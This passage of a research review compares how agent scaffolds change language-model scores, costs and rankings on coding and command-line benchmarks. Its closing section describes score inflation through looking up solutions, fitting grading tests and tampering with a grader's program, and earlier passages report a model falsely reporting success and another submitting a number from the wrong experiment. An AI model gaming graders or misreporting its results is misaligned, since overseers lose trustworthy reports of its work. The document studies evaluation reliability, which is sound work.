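### Sixty-six configurations

*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) reports a much larger crossed comparison. It covers five models, each run in each of four scaffolds: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, PI and openJiuwen. The three benchmarks were TUA-Bench (120 general command-line tasks), ALE-CLI (99 professional workflows) and 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. This gives 60 configurations, and six more pair Claude with Claude Code and GPT with Codex on each benchmark.

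The scaffolds mostly kept their default settings. openJiuwen is a framework rather than a finished product, so the researchers assembled a coding system from its parts. On two of the benchmarks, they also set it to show the model the remaining time, which may have given openJiuwen a small advantage.

These are the shares of Terminal-Bench 4 tasks that each system solved:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
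|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 49.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% | – |

Claude led GPT by 7.9 points in OpenHands but trailed it by 12.7 to 30.2 points in the other three shared scaffolds. A leaderboard using only OpenHands would rank the two models differently from one using only PI. The best scaffold also changed between benchmarks for four of the five models. The exception was Kimi, which did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, with leads of 5.6 to 11.1 points.

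Models did not always score highest in their own vendor's scaffold. Claude Code gave Claude its highest score on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but trailed OpenHands by 7.9 points on Terminal-Bench. Codex never gave GPT its highest score, trailing the best alternative by 2.2 to 4.8 points. Of the four scaffolds tested with DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek Harness scored highest on Terminal-Bench, by one task, and lowest on the other two benchmarks.

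Costs varied even more than scores. On Terminal-Bench, GPT cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it scored lower. Its runs used 2,560 model calls in PI and 11,879 in DeepSeek Harness. Claude cost $20.28 per task in PI, its worst scaffold, and about $12.93 in OpenHands, its best.

### Dividing a gain of two tasks

Suppose a team moves from Claude in OpenHands to GPT in PI. These are the four relevant results, in tasks solved out of 63:

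| | OpenHands | PI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 19 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 38 |

The team gains two tasks, or 3.2 percentage points. The credit for the model depends on which replacement comes first:

| Order of replacement | Credit to the model | Credit to the scaffold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model first | −7.9 | +11.1 | +3.2 |
| Scaffold first | +30.2 | −27.0 | +3.2 |
| Average of the two | +11.1 | −7.9 | +3.2 |

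(It is a coincidence that 7.9 and 11.1 each appear twice.)

The averages in the last row are Shapley values, which come from the theory of how players in a cooperative game should divide their winnings. A part's Shapley value is its contribution averaged over every order in which the parts could be added. With only two parts, it equals the part's main effect.

The averages add up to the total because the credits in each order do, but neither average describes a replacement the team could make. The interaction is (38 − 31) − (19 − 36) = 24 tasks, or 38.1 points, and every replacement differs from its average by half of that, about 19 points. GPT's average is 11.1 points higher than Claude's, yet a team that runs Claude in OpenHands will lose 7.9 points if it changes only the model. If a team that runs GPT in OpenHands rejects PI because it lowers the score by 7.9 points on average, it will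 miss a gain of 11.1 points.

The averages also depend on which scaffolds are compared, so they don't measure the two models alone. If openJiuwen replaces PI, the average credit for switching from Claude to GPT falls from 11.1 to 2.4 points. Over all four shared scaffolds, it is 13.1 points.

The difference in cost is a better reason for the team to switch than the two extra tasks. Claude in OpenHands cost about $23 per solved task, while GPT in PI cost about $8.

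The same method works for the parts of a scaffold. *SkillShapley* (2026) uses it to value the individual steps of written instructions for a model. Five components can be added in 120 orders, but these involve only 32 different systems, so Liu could calculate exact values. On GSM8K, a set of maths word problems, the values for Llama 3.1 8B were 0.194 for tool use, 0.065 for reflection, 0.023 for structured reasoning, 0.015 for memory and −0.057 for planning. They add up to 0.24, the accuracy of the full system. Yet removing planning from that system raised its accuracy by 0.18, to 0.42, which is about three times the change that planning's Shapley value would suggest. Anyone deciding whether to remove planning from the full system needs the ablation result, because the Shapley value averages planning's effect over all 120 orders.

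### Whether failures reached the model

Li and colleagues examined recorded runs to find out why a scaffold suited one model and not another. They chose ten pairs of Terminal-Bench runs, where each pair used the same model on the same task, once in OpenHands and once in PI. They then classified 192 signs of failure and the responses to them. The model initiated 180 of the responses. In 133 cases it diagnosed the problem or made a targeted fix, and 116 of these attempts worked. Models could usually repair a failure that they saw, so success depended a lot on whether the scaffold reported the failure in a usable form.

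PI's shell, for example, has no default time limit. In 34 runs on Terminal-Bench and TUA-Bench, the final command never returned, so the model received no error to act on. One TUA-Bench task was to move text in an image with the editor GIMP. Kimi left out the command that closes the program, and GIMP waited for more input. In PI, the run hung until the 40-minute deadline. In openJiuwen, the shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then identified the missing command, checked the image GIMP had already saved, and passed. GPT set its own time limits on 56% to 67% of its shell calls in PI, which may be one reason it did well there.

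OpenHands stops a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. It ended 55 runs this way, and in 48 of them Kimi had repeatedly sent an edit command without the required content. Only one of the 55 runs scored above zero. Kimi did not make this mistake in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files. openJiuwen also prompts the model to continue when a reply reaches the output limit, whereas PI ends the run. Of 100 runs that openJiuwen resumed, 48 scored above zero.

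Much of what looks like fit between a model and a scaffold may therefore come from a few default settings that a developer could change quickly. Some of it comes from connection errors at the model provider, which have little to do with either the model or the scaffold. These errors cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 PI runs on Terminal-Bench, and Li and colleagues counted those runs as failures. They don't report how much of Claude's drop in PI came from hanging commands or other defaults, so the largest effect in the worked example remains mostly unexplained.

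A prompt to check the work again was much less useful than a timeout. openJiuwen sent this prompt on 54 of Kimi's 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, but it didn't decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs the researchers read. One task was to design the circuit of an 8-bit game console whose video output had to match a reference exactly. Kimi reached a mismatch of zero by comparing frame 60 of its own software model with frame 40 of the circuit's output. After the prompt, it repeated this flawed comparison and reported success. The grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong.

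### How much 63 tasks can show

Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure how much results vary between runs. All the systems attempted the same tasks, so a paired test can still compare two of them by counting only the tasks on which their outcomes differ.

In OpenHands, Claude solved five more tasks than GPT. The strongest case for Claude is that it solved five tasks GPT didn't and GPT solved none that Claude didn't, but chance would produce a split that lopsided about 6% of the time. In PI, GPT solved 19 more tasks than Claude. Chance would produce such a gap only about 2% of the time even in the weakest case for GPT, where the two models solved no tasks in common. GPT's lead in PI is therefore fairly secure, but Claude's lead in OpenHands isn't, and the ranking reverses only if both leads are real.

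The evidence for the interaction is stronger than the evidence for the model and scaffold averages. If the four results are treated as independent, the interaction estimate of 38.1 points has a standard error of about 12, so it is about three standard errors from zero. The averages for the model and the scaffold have standard errors of about 6 points and are only 1.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. But the shared Terminal-Bench grid contains 60 possible combinations of two models and two scaffolds, and this one has the largest interaction, so part of its size is probably due to luck.

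Repeated runs would help because scores vary from run to run. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of their systems ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between a system's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points, and setting the temperature to zero didn't remove the variation. The gaps would be larger with 63 tasks.

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied a single task in depth: improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each pairing of model and scaffold 52 times. When they compared averages of three runs, the weaker of two pairings on the same model came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate the number of runs needed per system as

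16 × (standard deviation between runs)² ÷ (difference to detect)²

This gives about 66 runs per scaffold for the widest gap between two scaffolds on the same model in their main experiment. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about twice as many runs in each of the four combinations of model and scaffold. They did find an interaction with their 52 runs. A larger model improved the prediction score by 0.0152 in the scaffold pi and by 0.0055 in OpenCode, and the two improvements differed by 3.3 standard errors.

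Extra runs can't replace extra tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparison with five tasks and three runs of each. The correct analysis first averages each task's three runs, which leaves five paired observations rather than 15. With this analysis, the difference was no longer significant (t = 2.41, where 2.78 was needed). In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang and colleagues also treat the task as the unit when they calculate margins of error. They draw tasks at random 2,000 times, keeping all of a task's runs in every pairing together, and recalculate the results each time.

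### Choosing the best scaffold afterwards

The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average error:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and κ is the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are candidates. For four candidates, κ is 1.03. If four scaffolds are equally good and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 4 points, the one with the highest score will look about 4 points better than it is, on average.

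Li and colleagues compare each vendor scaffold with the best of four alternatives, which favors the alternatives because the highest of four scores is likely to be partly luck. The variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured would correspond to a standard deviation of roughly 4 points on 63 tasks and 3 points on 100 to 120, though this estimate is rough because the models and benchmarks differ. With that much variation, Codex could trail the best alternative by 3 or 4 points on average even if all five scaffolds were equally good for GPT. Its actual deficits of 2.7, 2.2 and 4.8 points are therefore weak evidence that it is a poor choice. The same effect makes Claude Code's two wins somewhat more impressive.

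Chance could also explain why the best scaffold changed between benchmarks. If the rankings were random, a given model would keep the same winner on all three benchmarks only about 5% of the time, so a change for four of the five models would be unsurprising. Chance is a less likely explanation for Kimi's results because the margins were large. On Terminal-Bench, openJiuwen did better than the runner-up on eight tasks and worse on one.

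The remedy is to measure the winner again with fresh runs. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), which describes improving a scaffold automatically, reports that three versions scored 0.316, 0.327 and 0.323 when they were selected, but 0.282, 0.288 and 0.305 in new runs. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) found a similar, consistent upward bias when researchers tune a system and then report the score used to select the winner.

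### Varying how much the scaffold decides

Comparing OpenHands with PI doesn't show how much of the work each scaffold does for the model. In September 2026, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, proposed describing a scaffold by the decisions it takes from the model, and varying their number deliberately. Their test task is to download trade records page by page from a simulated service that produces errors, duplicates and misleading summary rows, and then to submit a clean set. They define three levels:

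| Level | What the scaffold does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Retries after errors, fetches every page, cleans the records and submits them | Fills in a template |
| L1 | Fetches the pages and writes the final file | Chooses whether to retry or skip after an error |
| L2 | Carries out the model's tool calls | Makes all the decisions and writes out the records |

At L0, seven models submitted identical files and all scored 1.0 for accuracy. At L2, Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 still scored 1.0, but GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero. Each score is an average of five runs. We can learn almost nothing about the models from the L0 scores, because the scaffold made every difficult decision at that level.

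Zhang and colleagues conclude that a score supports a claim about a model only if the scaffold lets the model make the decisions that the benchmark is supposed to test. The same condition applies to engineering benchmarks, which test different decisions. The stent study mainly tested the choice of shape, while FEABench tested the simulation set-up.

The levels are an imperfect measure. L2 also tests whether a model can copy out a long list of records. Llama retrieved about 83% of the records at L1 but submitted an empty file at L2. The only decision left to the models at L1 was whether to skip, and none did in 120 runs, so that decision couldn't distinguish between them. Several decisions shift between scaffold and model from L0 to L2, so attributing the score gap to any one of them would require further ablations.

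Zhang and colleagues also switched between the four scaffolds that come with τ-bench, the customer service benchmark. This changed a model's score by up to 0.267, but that is only four of 15 tasks, a difference they consider comparable to the noise in single runs.

The scaffold level that best measures a model may be the wrong one for practical work. L0 is the better scaffold for a team that only needs the trade records, because even the weakest model gets them right with it.

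## What studies that swap models and scaffolds found

Published estimates of how much the scaffold matters vary widely. In one study, changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points. In another, the scaffold explained 0.29% of the variance in the results. These figures measure different quantities, but the studies' findings also differ. Nearly all the tasks in these studies are software repair, research questions or office work, so the size of the effect may differ in engineering design.

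### Gaps of ten points or more

GAIA is a set of questions that require a system to search the web, read files and reason over several steps. For *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, then ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. One scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The planner-actor-rater scaffold uses separate model calls to plan, act and review. The planner-then-executor scaffold has the model write a full plan before it uses any tool.

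The table shows the gap in points between each model's best and worst scaffold on the 86 harder questions. A fault in Anthropic's API ended many Claude runs in the two planning scaffolds. The first column counts those runs as wrong, and the second leaves them out.

| Model | Interrupted runs counted as wrong | Interrupted runs left out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 22 |
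| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6 | 6 |

The 28-point gap for Opus (56% against 84%) may be too large because it excludes the runs that the fault interrupted. The fault occurred when the system fetched web pages, and questions that need many pages are probably harder, so excluding those runs may make the planning scaffolds look better than they are. The 14-point gap is presumably too small because it counts every interrupted run as a failure, and some would have succeeded.

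ReAct also had a full web browser instead of a search tool, and it had no text editor. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them better isolates the effect of how the work is organised. Gemini scored 86.0% on the harder questions with planner-then-executor and 75.2% with planner-actor-rater, which suggests that organisation alone can change the score by about 11 points. However, Starace ran all the models with their reasoning mode off, contrary to the original plan. A scaffold that requires planning may help less when the model already reasons at length before acting.

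*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, it compares a specialised scaffold with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which requires rerunning the code behind published research, and in 11 of 12 on a small subset of SWE-bench Verified. Some gaps were very large. GPT-5 scored 46% on SWE-bench in the specialised scaffold and 12% in the general one, according to leaderboard figures quoted in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang and colleagues).

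Zhang and colleagues also cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer software tasks. The model solved 45.9% of them in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. This 9.5-point difference from changing the scaffold is about twice the 4.9-point spread among the six leading models in the standard scaffold. The figures come second-hand from the vendor Morph rather than from a controlled experiment, and they predate repairs to many of the benchmark's tasks.

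### Gaps of a few points

In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) describe a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro with 642 tasks. They ran three open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, in three scaffolds. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single shell tool, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the number solved out of the 51 hardest in parentheses.

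| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

In February 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared its own general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex. It measured each system's time horizon, which is roughly how long a human would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of random resamples of the results, so neither scaffold was clearly better. GPT-5 had a longer time horizon in Codex than in METR's Triframe scaffold in only 14.5% of resamples, so Triframe may have been slightly better, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

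Claude Code's time horizon barely changed with four times the token budget, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain the result. METR points out that Claude Code and Codex are designed for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 48% to 50% of them, depending on the scaffold, and MiniMax M2.5 solved 38% to 46%. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out larger differences between scaffolds.

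Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, provide better evidence that the gaps between scaffolds are often small, because they also reran unchanged systems. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and four of those models on 447 other tasks. No scaffold was consistently best. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. For individual models, the study ruled out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of the 12 comparisons between scaffolds.

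There were exceptions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds with Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks, but the two scored nearly the same on the larger set.

In *Harness-Bench*, Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a wider choice of scaffolds. They ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks from office work, software and data management, with partial credit for unfinished work. Scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine of the models and by 39.2 points for Qwen3.8-27B.

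### What a share of variance measures

Dan and colleagues split the variance in their 5,778 solved-or-failed outcomes by source. The task explained 31.7%, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36%. They call the remaining 65.0% variation between runs.

A share of 0.29% sounds negligible, but even a large gap between averages explains little of the variance in single outcomes. If a share p of all attempts succeeds, the variance of one outcome is p(1 − p). Suppose half the attempts use one scaffold, half use another, and their success rates differ by d. Each scaffold's average is then d/2 away from the overall average, so

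share explained by the scaffold = (d/2)² / (p(1 − p))

For Claude Opus 4.5's rates of 45.9% and 55.4%, the difference d is 0.095 and the mean p is about 0.51, so the scaffold would explain only 0.9% of the variance in a single outcome. Even for Opus 4.7's rates of 56% and 84% on GAIA, it would explain only 9%. Most of the variance comes from luck and the difficulty of the task. Averaging over hundreds of tasks removes much of that variance but leaves the gap between the scaffolds.

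The same reasoning applies to the results of Dan and colleagues. Averaged over the three models, the scaffolds solved 92.2%, 94.3% and 95.2% of tasks. That three-point spread accounts for about 0.3% of the variance. The model's share is also tiny, although Inkling's success rate was on average about eight points lower than that of the other two models. A team choosing between systems should therefore compare success rates, because the shares of variance make every choice look unimportant.

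The remaining 65.0% includes both luck and any tendency of a model or scaffold to do well on particular tasks, because each combination of model and scaffold made one counted attempt per task. Separating the two requires repeated runs.

When Liu and Han repeated runs on their 45 hardest tasks with nothing changed, the outcome differed on 13% of tasks (the median over pairs of runs). Changing the scaffold also altered 13% of outcomes, while changing the model altered 26%. On 12 tasks, two scaffolds had different outcomes in both of two runs. The same scaffold won both times on five of these tasks, and the winner changed on seven. In the same comparison of two Qwen models in one scaffold, the same model won both times on 10 of 15 tasks. These counts are small, but they suggest that much of the apparent difference in outcomes between general coding scaffolds is due to chance.

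### Similar models or similar scaffolds

The relative importance of models and scaffolds also depends on which ones researchers select. Zhang and colleagues tested three models with three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, running each combination twice. They chose models with similar scores on a public leaderboard but designed the scaffolds to differ. The minimal scaffold had no retries, context compression or checks. The fullest had all three and could also return to an earlier state after an error.

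Each model scored 8.5 to 13.0 points higher with the fullest scaffold than with the minimal one. With the same scaffold, the models' scores differed by at most 5 points. The variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, by contrast, the model accounted for nine times as much of the variance as the scaffold. That study compared two strong models and a clearly weaker one, and all its scaffolds gave the model a working shell.

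The ratio of 7.8 is also less informative than it looks. Chance alone might give single runs on 100 tasks a standard deviation of about 3 points. The scores of three equally good models, averaged over two runs each, would then have a variance of about 3 squared points, which is more than the 2.4 measured between the models. The experiment therefore didn't detect any difference between the models, and the six changes in their ranking could be luck. The gain from the fullest scaffold is too large and consistent to dismiss as luck.

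General coding products may now be so similar that swapping one for another changes little. Specialised scaffolds, including many used in engineering, can differ more, as in the comparisons by Kapoor and colleagues. Wang's Modelica system, for example, differs from Claude Code much more than OpenCode does. Small gaps between coding products are therefore weak evidence about what an engineering scaffold adds.

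Differences between scaffolds are also harder to detect when a model solves nearly every task. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tasks, so a better scaffold could raise their scores only slightly. Inkling's scores with Pi and OpenCode differed by 7.5 points overall, but by 22 points on the 51 hardest tasks. However, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of those hard tasks in every scaffold, so the ceiling doesn't fully explain why its scores varied so little.

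Some of the largest gaps have a simple technical cause. In *Harness-Bench*, Qwen3.8-27B often tried to call a file-reading tool that the Goose scaffold doesn't have, doing so 68 times in the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected. Other models read the files through the shell instead. Qwen scored 25.9 in Goose and 65.1 in OpenCode, which has the tool, although in some runs it also failed to act on what it had read. In the study by Liu and Han, when a reply from the same model reached the maximum length, Claude Code prompted the model to continue but OpenCode didn't. This ended 34 OpenCode runs, 33 of which failed.

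A developer could fix either problem without redesigning the scaffold. Without such a defect, matching scaffolds to models may help little. Yao and colleagues used some tasks to choose a scaffold for each model, then tested the choices on other tasks. Compared with using one shared scaffold, the average score changed by at most 0.14 points, and the share of tasks completed in full rose by 2.5 to 2.7 points.

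### Whether scaffolds matter less as models improve

In *Harness-Bench*, models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76), perhaps because a better model can recover from a poor scaffold by itself. Part of this correlation is automatic, since one very poor pairing lowers a model's average and increases its spread. Without Qwen, the correlation was still −0.67. But strong models were still sensitive to the scaffold when Yao and colleagues counted only tasks completed in full. GLM-5.3 completed 35.8% of tasks in OpenCode and 22.3% in Codex.

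The GAIA results depend on question difficulty. With the interrupted runs left out, the gap on the easier questions fell from 25 points for Claude Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, as Starace had predicted. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest Claude model was no less sensitive to the scaffold than the weakest. The reason may be that a strong model can solve easy questions in almost any scaffold but still needs help near the limit of its ability. However, the comparison is less reliable for the harder questions because of the differences in tools and the interrupted runs.

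*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 39 tasks from a corrected version of CORE-Bench Hard. CORE-Agent is the specialised scaffold for this benchmark.

| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

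The gap between the best and worst scaffold was three tasks with Opus 4.5 and seven with Opus 4.6. CORE-Agent was the best scaffold for Opus 4.6 and by far the worst for GPT-5.4, so a specialised scaffold doesn't suit every model. Reasoning settings differed between some runs, which makes small gaps hard to interpret.

A model can compensate for a fault in its scaffold. In one task, CORE-Agent's links to the data pointed to the wrong folder. Opus 4.6 repaired the links and got the right answer, while GPT-5.4 searched the web for the published result and submitted a number from a different experiment. GPT-5.4 could make such repairs, since it passed the same task in Codex after fixing a different technical problem.

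Scaffolds with similar totals can also fail on different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks with CORE-Agent and 32 with OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks (31%). Nadgir and colleagues take this as a sign that scaffolds change which tasks a model can solve. Their comparison has no repeated runs of these two systems, so some of the difference is probably due to chance. Two systems that each failed seven tasks at random would disagree on about 11 or 12.

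Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in accuracy than models did, after accounting for price and benchmark. But most scaffolds in the data appear on only one benchmark, and some, such as Claude Code, appear with only one company's models, which makes it hard to separate the scaffolds' effects from those of the benchmarks and models. They expect scaffolds to remain important or become more so, but they present this as a personal view and acknowledge that their data can't show a trend over time.

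The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that better models depend less on the scaffold for tasks they have nearly mastered. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models in these comparisons, solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks in every run by Liu and Han. There is no clear decline in dependence on the scaffold for tasks at the edge of a model's ability. A proper test would run the same scaffolds repeatedly with several generations of models, on enough difficult tasks.

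### The same result at a different cost

Scaffolds can change the cost of a result much more than its quality. Liu and Han found that each task solved with GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest.

Three things determine the amount of input: the fixed instructions and tool descriptions that the scaffold sends with every model call, the amount of text each step adds to the history, and the number of steps. If the fixed part has P tokens and each step adds g tokens, then n steps send a total of

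nP + g × n(n − 1)/2

tokens, as long as the scaffold doesn't shorten the history. The first term grows in proportion to the number of steps, and the second roughly with its square. The fixed part is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, however, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps on average and Claude Code took 104. If each step added 500 tokens in both scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent would send 5.0 million tokens and Claude Code 4.4 million. The scaffold with the shorter instructions also used the most tokens in the actual runs.

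Spending more doesn't reliably improve results. Yao and colleagues found that, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the scaffold Nanobot cost $0.95 per task and fully completed 24.8% of tasks, while OpenClaw cost $0.32 and fully completed 31.0%. Nanobot made an average of 38 model calls per task, compared with 11 for OpenClaw. Dan and colleagues found that Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about the same number in all three scaffolds tested.

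The most striking ratios in token use are less reliable. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's reported total is 28,142 tokens per solved task. It solved 24 of 50 tasks and took about 18 turns per task, so it would have used only about 750 tokens per turn. The fixed instructions in mini-SWE-agent alone are longer than that, and Goose would also have to send the history each turn. Goose's token counter therefore probably left out most of the repeated input. In *Harness-Bench*, which counts all input and output, OpenCode used only 1.3 times as many tokens as Goose on average.

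Kapoor and colleagues attribute a ninefold difference in cost to the choice of scaffold, but they compare GPT-5 in one web-browsing scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4 in another, so the model changes too. Gundlach and colleagues report cost differences of up to 100 times at equal accuracy. They compare the cheapest results from each scaffold at a given accuracy, and those can come from different models.

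Token ratios also don't translate directly into cost ratios, because most of the input repeats earlier text, which providers store and charge for at a discount. According to Liu and Han, the discounted price was 29% of the normal price for GLM-5.3-Flash and 3% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the same long history cost much more with GLM relative to each model's normal price.

### The case for disclosing the scaffold

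Zhang and colleagues argue that scores on long tasks don't support a comparison between models unless the researchers disclose the scaffold. They accept two kinds of comparison: one that runs all models in the same specified scaffold, and a crossed design with at least two models and two scaffolds. In either case, every result should come with a "Harness Card" that describes:

- the execution environment and its limits
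- the tools and the format of their error messages
- how the scaffold selects, shortens and stores context
- the control loop and its rules for retrying
- what the scaffold records
- how it checks the work
- what it may do without human approval

Zhang and colleagues argue that even if everyone used a standard scaffold, it would suit some models better than others, as CORE-Agent suited Opus 4.6 but not GPT-5.4. Gundlach and colleagues recommend using the scaffold that people will actually use when the goal is to predict performance in practice, and trying several and taking the best score when the goal is to estimate the most a model can do. That best score needs to be confirmed in fresh runs.

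People use whole systems, and Zhang and colleagues agree that a buyer should judge them that way. But a leaderboard that ranks models needs to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. Buyers also need to know which scaffold was used, because a model's score in Claude Code is weak evidence of how the same model would perform in a company's own scaffold.

Disclosure has practical limits. Claude Code's source code isn't open, so outsiders can describe only part of it. Products also change quickly; Liu and Han used several releases of Claude Code in one study. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) proposes 12 dimensions for describing coding scaffolds, based on their source code, such as whether the user or the model controls the loop. A card that lists such differences helps researchers design a controlled comparison, but they still have to run one to learn which differences matter.

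Some details are worth reporting because they have already changed results or their interpretation:

| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version and reasoning setting | Turning off reasoning lowered Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but not in Claude Code or OpenCode (Liu and Han) |
| Scaffold version and any code added to connect it to the benchmark | One scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one, in a study that Liu and Han cite |
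| Time limits and what happens to unfinished work | Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks, but 65 of its unfinished patches passed (Dan and colleagues) |
| Treatment of failed runs | Dan and colleagues repeated runs that timed out without passing, which may have hidden the disadvantage of a slow scaffold |
| Number of runs and the results for each task | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's scores in three scaffolds were within 0.2 points in one run, but the next run showed a significant gap of 3.4 points (Liu and Han) |
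| Cost per solved task, with discounted input listed separately | Token totals can leave out repeated input, and providers charge different prices for it |

An engineering team should also report the versions of its simulator and libraries, which documents the system could search, and whether the system had access to the final tests. If the team can run only one extra experiment, repeating an unchanged run is a good choice. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks, with one run per scaffold, would detect a true gap of 13 points only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a gap of 5 points about four times out of five.

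## When the evaluation itself inflates the result

Repeating a run shows how much a score varies by chance, but it can't reveal a flaw in the evaluation that inflates every run. Tools make such flaws more serious because a system with a shell and a network connection may be able to find the answer, study the tests or alter the computer that runs the grader, whereas a model that answers in one shot has only its prompt and what it learned in training.

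### Higher scores without better designs

The simplest shortcut is to look up the solution. NIST, the US standards agency, calls it solution contamination when a system uses information that the evaluators didn't intend it to have and that wouldn't be available in the situation they want to imitate. Benchmarks of real software bugs are especially vulnerable to this, because later versions of the same public projects contain the fixes. Consulting the OpenFOAM tutorials is a borderline case, since engineers use them too.

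A system can also inflate its score by fitting the tests that grade it. If it learns the expected output for a particular input, it can return that value without doing the calculation. A system that makes many small changes and keeps whichever ones raise the score will also end up fitting the tests, even if this isn't deliberate.

The third possibility is to change the environment in which the grader runs. Some graders run in the same container (an isolated copy of an operating system) that the system has just used. Dan and colleagues examined such a set-up and found that a script could get full marks without editing any source code, by tampering with a program the grader relied on.

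### Known requirements and known test cases

Checking a design repeatedly against the grader can be legitimate. In the finite-element study by Son and colleagues, the same CalculiX checks produce both the feedback and the final score, although the solver's input files and raw logs stay hidden. Son and colleagues argue that engineers also know the requirements from the start and work towards them. This is convincing as long as the stated requirements are all that the design has to meet, for example if a frame only has to survive four specified load cases.

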